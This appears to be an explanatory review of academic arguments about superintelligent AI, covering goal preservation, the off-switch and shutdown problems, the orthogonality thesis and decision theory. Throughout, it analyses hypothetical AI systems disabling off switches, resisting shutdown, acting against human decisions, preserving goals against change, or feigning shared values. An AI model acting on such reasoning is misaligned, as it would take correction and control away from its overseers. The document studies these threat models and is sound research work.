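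Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals, and he expects the same mechanism to operate in many other decisions. But he does not estimate how common such decisions are, so his result does not give an overall probability that a superintelligence would protect its goals. He also doubts that the bias makes human extinction likely, because people might both threaten Sia's desires and help satisfy them.

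The calculation assumes that Sia uses her present desires to judge what will happen after they change. A hedonistic Sia would instead consider how satisfied she would be afterwards, and might choose desires that are easier to satisfy. Sia might also care less about keeping her desires if she could bind herself to a plan, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. If she could ensure that she would take B whatever she later wanted, she could change her desires and still get the prize.

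A machine will therefore protect its goal if it foresees how a change to that goal would affect its behaviour, judges the future by its present goal even if it will later have a different one, and would not gain enough from the change to make up for the loss. The definition of rationality does not guarantee that a machine will meet these conditions. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build hedonistic or ignorant agents instead. People do not always meet them either. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, knowing that this will make them value the child for its own sake, although they may not even like children now.

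One of Southan's readers argued that machines will probably protect their goals anyway, because humans roughly do, current models seem to, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that don't. Southan thought this was a strong argument, though it would not apply to a superintelligence unlike any mind we know, a case Omohundro and Bostrom had wanted to cover. The argument depends on what training produces, so the best evidence will come from how trained models behave, including those that reason about their own training.

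## It would resist being switched off

If a machine misbehaved, people could try to switch it off. Some writers think it would have no reason to object unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell disagrees, and his argument has three steps:

1. A robot must fetch the coffee.
2. It cannot do that if it is dead.
3. So it must disable its off switch.

Russell (2017) argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone, and 1 if it can disable the switch without losing any reward. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence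 between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell gives a starker version, in which the robot can press a button that switches off the human. He says the robot will press it however unlikely the human is to interfere, and calls this "a simple mathematical observation".

He is right about the robot he describes, but a small change to its goals can reverse the result. If the robot also disliked tampering with the switch, and this dislike subtracted 0.02 from the value of disabling it, disabling the switch would be worth only 0.98 and the robot would leave it alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the same objection he made to power-seeking: survival may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. The arguments about power also apply to survival, since Tarsney counts survival as a form of power and Turner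 and colleagues' model includes a shutdown state.

### The Off-Switch Game

An agent can also maximise expected utility and want to keep its off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, describe a robot that wants whatever is best for a certain human. It is considering an action but does not know whether the action would be good for her. It has three options:

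- Act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −20) = 7. If she knows whether the action is good and always decides correctly, she will stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 0) = 9, and the robot waits.

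Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human always decides correctly, waiting for that decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to I. J. Good's theorem about free information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

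The result depends on her having a reason for her decision. If she switched the robot off at random one time in ten, as lightning might, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the robot would act at once. For Russell's coffee robot, a person at the switch is no different from lightning, because it can learn nothing about the value of coffee from what she does. Making that robot unsure of its goal would not be enough to stop it disabling the switch. If it didn't know whether coffee or tea earned a higher reward, and couldn't find out, it would act as if each drink earned its average reward.

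People also make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. When she errs more often than that, the robot does better by her standards if it ignores her. We would sometimes want this, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

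### An agent that becomes certain

A common reply to the Off-Switch Game is that an agent which becomes certain will stop deferring. In the example, the robot tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 2% of the time |
| 99.9% | 0.2% of the time |

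A robot that is completely certain will wait only for a human who never errs, and even then it gains nothing by waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty.

A robot can be certain about what is good for people and still be wrong, which is a problem for defenders who argue that a robot that really knows this does not need an off switch. A robot might also know exactly what someone wants but lack a fact that would show her its plan was disastrous. Designers can't solve this simply by keeping the robot very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies is less useful, because it is worse at choosing which actions to propose.

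*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of error can lead an AI assistant to act without asking. In its example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be any number from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40 and asking her first has an expected value of 40.5, so Rob asks. But if Rob thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer will be misleading, it books without asking. Rob might mishear her, or she might be deceiving herself about what she wants.

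Neth also points out that valuing information is different from deferring. In the earlier example, suppose the human is wrong 20% of the time, and she says no. The robot will still be about 69% sure that the action is good, so going ahead is worth about 0.8 on average. If the robot can hear her answer and then decide for itself, it loses nothing by listening, but it will go ahead despite her no.

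Whether the robot defers therefore depends on its initial beliefs about people. Neth thinks the right initial beliefs are presumably as hard to specify as the right goal, and the Off-Switch Game was supposed to free designers from having to specify the goal correctly. This is a serious objection to the claim that machines are guaranteed to defer. It doesn't establish how often a well-designed machine would defer, though Neth sees no good reason to assume that failures would be extremely rare.

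### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The robot in the Off-Switch Game has a very specific goal. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks more generally which agents will care whether someone presses their shutdown button. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely. If it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will make a press less likely. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will make one more likely. The theorem assumes that the agent:

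- has transitive preferences
- ranks any two options in the same way whatever else is available
- thinks at least one step ahead
- prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers
- does not care about shifts of probability between prospects it finds equally good
- does not care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.

An agent trained to dislike interfering with its button could avoid the theorem by violating the last condition, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that this dislike was general and strong enough. No simple formula defines what counts as interference, so the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds that came up in training.

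An agent could also leave the button alone if it had no preference about what followed. Thornley's second theorem shows that this will be rare if its preferences are complete as well as transitive. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in a life that is either short or long. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If it considers three facts in a short life exactly as good as two in a long one, it must prefer four in a short life to two in a long one, and three in a long life to three in a short one. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life, so the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one.

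The third theorem takes the agent's patience into account. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, and does not care about surviving for an extra step in which it discovers nothing. It would then give up the 50 facts if doing so prevented a shutdown and let it discover the 101. A more patient agent would give up even more. Impatience might make an agent easier to switch off, but would also make it less useful, since most worthwhile projects take time.

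These theorems do not imply that every agent resists shutdown. Some will seek it, and an agent that happens to value a short life and a long one equally may do neither. But Thornley points out that any improvement to one of the two lives, however small, gives a complete agent a preference between them.

### How incomplete preferences would help

The second and third theorems assume completeness, so Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that violates it. Like his agent with the egg and the album, this agent has preference gaps but can avoid money pumps. It has these gaps only between lives of different lengths, and improving either life does not create a preference.

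For example, suppose an agent wants only paperclips, and resisting shutdown would cost it one paperclip but make a longer life more likely:

| Choice | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two choices, resisting or allowing shutdown, separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether it runs for a short time or a long time, so it allows shutdown.

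This reasoning also requires the principle that an agent will not give up anything it values to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. Thornley defends this principle with the example of an ice cream shop where a spinning wheel determines the flavour. A customer who has no preference among the flavours would not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. The principle is plausible, but the result covers only cases in which the agent must give something up to resist shutdown.

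Thorstad objects that such an agent could be much less useful. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five by pressing a button, which gives it time to collect more coins. An agent trained to be neutral about the length of the game extends it only half the time, however many coins it could gain. Thorstad compares the agent to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

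Thornley had considered a similar comparison, in which a car owner refuses to pay a shady character $10 to protect the car. Refusing is a mistake because the car owner would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than save the money and have a broken one. Thornley's agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But the agent's owner may want the extra coins, so Thorstad's point about usefulness still holds. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches, treating shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it does not fully know.

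### Is the Off-Switch Game a parody of the coffee argument?

Russell (2019) presented the coffee argument and the Off-Switch Game in the same talk. Each begins with a robot that maximises expected utility, but the robot in the coffee argument disables its off switch, while the one in the Off-Switch Game keeps it. If the coffee argument is supposed to show that any rational machine resists shutdown, the Off-Switch Game is a counterexample, because its robot is just as rational.

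Russell's two results are compatible because each holds for a different kind of robot. The first robot's only goal is to get coffee. The second robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is and trusts her to know. Russell uses the first result to argue against giving machines fixed objectives, and the second to recommend an alternative.

Rationality leaves open what an agent believes as well as what its goals are. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −20, a robot with the same goal waits for the human's decision if it thinks she errs 10% of the time, but not if it thinks she errs 20% of the time.

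A defender of the coffee argument can still claim that most possible goals favour resistance. As with power-seeking, this is weak evidence about the goals a real machine will have, and many developers are trying to build machines that care what people want.

Thorstad argues that a request to shut down can itself change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A machine might likewise expect to do more good by staying on. But an urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, so a machine that cares about avoiding the disaster may then prefer to shut down. This is compatible with Thornley's first theorem, because the machine still acts on its preferences.

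The request would have the opposite effect on the coffee robot, which would learn only that someone was about to switch it off and so would have a stronger reason to disable the switch. Thorstad replies that people who expect a catastrophe need to argue, not just assume, that machines will care so little about human preferences. People who expect machines to defer also need evidence about training.

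## It could have any goal, or it would be good

Whether a machine would disable its off switch depends partly on how much it cares about people. Two arguments try to settle this from the definition of rationality, and they reach very different conclusions. The first treats rationality as a matter of choosing good means:

1. A perfectly rational agent takes the best available means to its ends.
2. An agent can do this whatever its ends are.
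3. So a perfectly rational agent could have any ends at all.

The second treats rationality as a matter of responding to reasons:

1. A perfectly rational agent does whatever it has most reason to do.
2. Every agent has most reason to do what is morally right.
3. So a perfectly rational agent does what is morally right.

The first argument owes most to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) explains that, for a Humean, people should change beliefs that don't fit the world, but can try to change the world to fit their desires. The second argument is closer to Kant, whose followers think that some ways of acting are more rational than others whatever a person wants.

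Chalmers noted that, on the Kantian view, if more intelligent machines are more rational, and more rational machines are more moral, then Good's intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". He leaned towards Hume's view. He also noted that Kant's kind of rationality may include morality by definition, in which case a machine could be extremely intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense.

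Both arguments are valid, as are Plantinga's modal argument and its reversal. Unlike in Plantinga's case, all the premises here could be true together, because "perfectly rational" means something different in each argument. Omohundro's chess robot could meet the first definition and fail the second. A Kantian might then refuse to call it perfectly rational, but it would still rob the bank. Each conclusion also follows almost directly from its definition. The first definition leaves out ends, so it cannot exclude any, and the second counts moral reasons among those a rational agent must follow. We cannot learn from either definition which kind of agent a particular machine would be.

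### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom avoided the dispute over the word "rational" by making a claim about intelligence, by which he meant skill at prediction and planning. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles", like the axes of a graph. If one axis shows intelligence and the other shows goals, almost every point on the graph represents a possible agent. Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

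The thesis fits Hume's view well, but Bostrom described three ways it could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. Or someone might build a system so alien that it has nothing like a belief or a desire. Bostrom could even accept that a fully rational agent must be moral, since a machine might plan superbly but still lack something else that full rationality requires.

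Some critics doubt that intelligence and values can be separated so cleanly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation highly unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This is plausible for animals, but it doesn't mean the values must be good, since a tiger's intelligence serves the tiger's own needs. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends the separation by distinguishing intelligence, the ability to pursue a goal, from wisdom, the ability to consider whether the goal is worth pursuing. That makes the separation easy to accept, but only because "intelligence" now excludes the ability to judge goals.

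### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who warn about superintelligence do not keep to such a narrow meaning. They reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal.
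3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, but at a higher level. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If so, the argument is invalid.

They also doubt that anyone can repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, the second premise is doubtful, because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a machine with far more general intelligence should be able to do so too. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise is doubtful. The Go program AlphaGo plays better than people do, but it threatens nobody because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become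 dangerous, it would have to consider actions outside the game, as Omohundro's robot does when it thinks of robbing banks.

Müller and Cannon then ask why a vastly improved AlphaGo that can think beyond the game would not also question its goal. In the usual stories, it can work out that it could win by bribing its opponent, and that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but it never concludes that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this line between the thoughts it can and cannot have arbitrary.

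Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that is good at achieving goals in the real world would be hard to control, and it would also have to be able to think about ethics. But a machine may be able to consider a claim without being able to accept it. For example, more intelligence would not help it conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false.

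For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" might mean fewer wins. If killing everyone would leave the number of wins unchanged, the claim that it has negative utility would then be false. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would judge whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal by the number of paperclips that would result. Häggström therefore expects a superintelligence to reflect on its final goal at least sometimes but rarely change it, except in special cases such as the bargains and threats that Miller and colleagues describe.

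This answers the charge that the argument has to equivocate, since both premises can use "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals in a wide range of situations. It is less successful at showing that the machine would keep its goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch. Häggström answered that such a machine would never really have been a paperclip maximiser. He, Miller and Yampolskiy say much the same of machines that tamper with their own records of success. Häggström now admits that his answer to Lindenfors is slightly circular, because he was assuming that a superintelligence can have a stable goal like making paperclips.

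One of Müller and Cannon's examples of reflection is an adult who lets a young child win at chess because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. But the adult presumably cared about the child before the game began, so the example doesn't explain how a machine that cared only about winning would come to care about anything else.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Dung accepts in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at moral reasoning. It might write excellent ethics papers and always know what it ought to do, yet not care, just as an anthropologist can learn exactly what a religion requires without wanting to obey it. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral knowledge.

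The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If they do, engineers might be unable to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Dung points out that this could make an immoral superintelligence unlikely, though not impossible. Railton's suggestion is partly a claim about how learning works, so researchers can look for evidence about it.

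A more ambitious argument uses three claims from moral philosophy to try to show that an agent that knows what is right will also care about doing it. The claims are that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right has some motivation to do it (moral internalism). Häggström's version requires the motivation to be strong enough to make the agent act, and he calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

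Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true share is probably lower. These figures measure opinion, not the probability that the views are true, but they are a reason not to dismiss the argument.

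Dung's main reply works even if the strongest form of internalism is true. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist will say that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, because it had no motivation to refrain. That changes how we describe the machine, not how it behaves. Internalism implies that anything that makes a sincere moral judgement has some moral motivation, but a superintelligence might never make such a judgement. Using internalism to show that it would be good repeats the mistake Kant found in the ontological argument, which infers from a definition that something exists.

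A machine that followed objective morality might not be safe for people either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of a superintelligence for which pleasure is the only good. It would have strong reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the machine would convert the other hundred billion galaxies. Oxford University Press adds that designers might make matters worse by trying to build a friendly machine. If a machine had to understand goals and suffering from the inside to be reliably friendly, that same understanding might let it discover that humans do not matter.

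### Learning what a paperclip is

Some philosophers have tried to derive morality from an idea of rationality that assumes much less. Sharadin summarises Christine Korsgaard's argument that all rational agents, whatever their goals, have a reason to value their own capacity for having goals. Korsgaard uses this to argue that being an agent at all commits one to morality. Allan Gibbard replied that the Roman emperor Caligula could have been perfectly coherent while aiming to cause as much suffering as possible.

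In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) accepts that consistency alone may not be enough. He starts instead from the difficulty of giving a machine any precise goal. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips that are 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at once. It also leaves open whether clips count when there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. If a paperclip has to be potentially useful, a machine that maximises paperclips is much less threatening.

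Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was. This seems impossible on Hume's view. If the machine adjusts its final goal for a reason, the reason must come from some deeper goal, which was already its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen answers that an agent can make a vague goal more precise by looking for the version that fits best with its other aims and beliefs. People seem to do this. When Scrooge comes to value good company more than money, it is hard to say whether he has a new final goal or has found a better way to be happy.

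Petersen then argues that this search would lead to ethics. A program that can copy itself has no sharp boundary between its own future and that of other programs that carry on its work. It expects those successors to serve its goals. By the same reasoning, it should regard itself as a successor of its human designers and interpret its goal according to what they wanted. Their goals are connected to those of other people, so it would try to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is at least close to ethical reasoning.

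The weakest step is from successors to predecessors. A machine wants its successors to share its goals because this helps to achieve them, but serving its designers' goals may not help at all. The founder of a company might want her heirs to run it as she did without wanting to run it as her grandfather would have. Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, because the argument needs several plausible claims to be true together. Six independent claims that were each 82% likely would have about a 30% chance of all being true. He also admits that if someone could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the dimensions, and this simple goal were enough for a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble".

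### Possible, easy or likely

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents could exist with any kind of goal. The strong form is that an intelligent agent's having a given goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could presumably follow the same reasoning. *Orthogonality*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise holds that pursuing a goal for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means to something else.

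Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains how the strong form could be false. An agent might keep wanting paperclips only if it were too bad at self-reflection to notice how pointless they are, and this defect might limit its intelligence. A superintelligence that made paperclips for payment would not need the defect, so it could be more intelligent. To support the strong form, researchers would need evidence that systems with pointless goals can become as capable as systems with sensible ones. For the weak form, a coherent description of one agent with a pointless goal is enough, because it shows that such an agent is logically possible.

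Neither form implies that dangerous goals are likely. Bostrom said in a footnote that his thesis was about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice. But he thought that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That claim needs separate support, and Petersen's questions about staples are a reason to doubt it.

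Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* goes beyond logical possibility and argues that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could create directly or indirectly. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong's wording suggests that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation, when he probably meant only that few combinations are impossible. It also objects that he argues only against the extreme view that every superintelligence people design would have one of a small set of goals. Some goals could be much more likely than others without being inevitable.

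Tarsney makes the more cautious claim that training a very intelligent system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, an unspoken assumption that more intelligent AI will be more moral. The orthogonality thesis gives us reason to question this assumption.

Dung finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning. Developers can choose almost any reward function, and the same methods will train a system to maximise it well. Some systems that play video games have learned to move in circles forever because this collects points. This is good evidence that great skill can serve a pointless aim within a game. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks from an arbitrary reward. Like the prediction that machines will overwrite their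 reward memory, the argument assumes that training with a reward produces a system that wants the reward.

Predictions of catastrophe need evidence about the goals that training is likely to produce. According to *IABIED Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is more hopeful about systems trained to have human-like goals. AI systems that have learned from many pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose, though a person drawing a face from memory might. If AI systems learned human values equally well, their goals might differ from ours no more than one person's differ from another's.

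Grace accepts that the argument would fail if training produced a system that only pretended to share human goals, since its real goals could be almost anything. The comparison with faces does little to rule this out, because a system can draw perfect faces without caring about them.

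## It would cooperate with its equals and agree with them

A superintelligence that did not care about people might still have to deal with other machines as capable as itself. In *Metamagical Themas*, the AI researcher Hofstadter (1985) argued that perfectly rational players cooperate even when they are all selfish, because they all reason the same way.

### One answer for every rational player

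Hofstadter's argument is about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. He used these payoffs, in dollars:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 each | 0 for the first, 5 for the second |
| First player defects | 5 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

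The argument runs as follows:

1. If reason dictates an answer, every perfectly rational player will reach it.
2. Both players are in the same situation, so either both cooperate or both defect.
3. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.
4. So reason dictates cooperating.

Hofstadter compared this to arithmetic. A girl who divides 507 by 13 can be sure that a boy across the country who does the same calculation correctly will also get 39, although neither influences the other.

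The usual argument for defecting starts from the same table. If the other player cooperates, defecting pays 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, it pays 1 instead of 0. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates, and suppose that nothing the first player does can change it:

Cooperating is worth 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

Defecting is worth 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 4p + 1

Defecting is worth more whatever p is, so an expected utility maximiser that reasons in this way defects.

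This reasoning also provides a parody of Hofstadter's argument. If there is one rational answer, and it is to defect, then all perfectly rational players defect. They choose alike, as he said they would, and get 1 each. To reach his conclusion, Hofstadter needs the further premise that a player should compare only the outcomes in which both players choose alike. He called players "superrational" if they take into account that they are in a group of superrational players. If being superrational means choosing whatever would be best if everyone chose it, superrational players trivially cooperate, but if it means only maximising expected utility, their cooperation does not follow.

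One can also doubt the first step, since reason might not dictate any answer. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician who specialised in logic, called the game a paradox with no rational solution and said he would therefore defect. Hofstadter asked how Wolf could say "therefore" if he thought the problem had no logical answer.

Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends by post, with real money from *Scientific American*. Each friend gave a single answer, which counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. Each would have received $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Hofstadter was dismayed that even some of the cooperators had what he considered the wrong reasons. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

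Hofstadter had expected most of his very bright friends to reach his answer, and he was wrong. He did not think they had reasoned perfectly, so the trial does not refute a claim about perfectly rational players. But a superintelligence would likewise need evidence about how other machines reason before relying on them to cooperate.

A superintelligence might need to be very confident that its equals will cooperate before it does so itself. In a game Wolf invented, each of twenty people can press a button to receive $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. If the others decide independently, holding back is the better choice only if each of them has less than about an 11% chance of pressing. With a thousand players, the limit falls to about 0.2%. Hofstadter described how a slight doubt could grow as each player realised the others must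 have it too, and he thought brighter players might give in to it sooner.

Reasoning alike can also be a disadvantage. In another of Hofstadter's games, twenty players can each claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one person claims. If they all reason to the same definite choice, they all lose. Their best strategy is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and claim only on one particular number, which gives each player slightly less than a 2% chance of winning.

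### Three theories of the best act

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should work out what would happen if it performed an act. Three leading theories all tell agents to maximise expected utility, but they use different probabilities:

- *Causal decision theory*: the agent considers what each act would cause.
- *Evidential decision theory*: the agent considers how likely each outcome would be if it learned that it had performed the act.
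- *Functional decision theory*: the agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure produced the act, both in itself and in anything else that runs or accurately predicts the same procedure.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed the third theory. Against an exact copy, with Hofstadter's payoffs, the theories give these results:

| Theory | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
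|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 3p | 4p + 1 | Defect |
| Evidential | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Functional | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

The causal agent treats p as fixed, because its choice does not cause its copy to do anything. Its copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each. The philosopher David Lewis accepted this result in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He held that it is rational to defect however alike the players are, and however certain they are that they will choose alike, because each does better by defecting than he would have done by cooperating. Leslie (1991) replied that a person with an exact double can "quasi-cause" the double's acts. Someone who wants to kill a bird in the double's half of the universe need only throw a stone in their own half, and Leslie thought this was as good as causing the bird's death.

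Lewis also argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. For an evidential or functional agent, taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of $11,000. A causal agent takes both, since its choice cannot change what is in the closed box.

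In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box ask those who take both why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis, who favoured taking both, answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that he never had the chance to choose a million, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. He regretfully called the dispute a standoff, since each side judges the result by its own conception of rationality.

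This disagreement can arise even if the other player is not an exact copy. With Hofstadter's payoffs, an evidential agent cooperates if it thinks that, whichever option it picks, the other player has more than a 5/7 chance (about 71%) of picking the same one. In Lewis's version, where the stakes are a thousand dollars and a million, the chance only has to be above 50.05%.

Evidential and functional agents behave differently when a correlation does not depend on how anyone decides. Suppose an arterial lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. On the standard account, an evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, although some philosophers have defended versions of evidential decision theory that avoid this conclusion. A functional agent that enjoys smoking will smoke, because its decision procedure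 does not affect whether it has the lesion.

They also differ over promises. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers to rescue someone dying in the desert in return for $1,000 once they reach the city. Causal and evidential agents would see no benefit in paying after they arrived, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them behind. A functional agent pays, because the driver's decision depended on an accurate prediction of whether it would pay.

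Yudkowsky and Soares admit a serious gap in their theory. A functional agent has to ask what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different answer, which is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 equalling something other than 7,336. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities. An exact copy poses little difficulty, because it will obviously give the same answer. But rival companies might build equally capable machines with different designs. The theory does not yet specify how much one such machine's choice depends on the other's procedure, so the definition is incomplete in the case that matters most for cooperation between equals.

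Philosophers also dispute whether the theory is correct. *On Functional Decision Theory* is by a journal referee who recommended major revisions to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and thinks their account is wrong. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is largely negative too. *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends the theory with cases it describes as less controversial than Newcomb's problem. In one such case, Death perfectly predicts which of two cities a person will be in tomorrow and waits there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a causal agent would refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that gave it a 50% chance of escaping, because it treats Death's location as independent of its choice and so thinks it already has at least a 50% chance without the coin. This is a strong objection to causal decision theory, but it does not fill the gap in the functional theory.

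Like functional decision theory, the alternative in Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* leads to cooperation. The paper defines a new kind of equilibrium in which the players' acts may be correlated, and finds that the best such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both to cooperate.

### Would a machine replace its decision theory?

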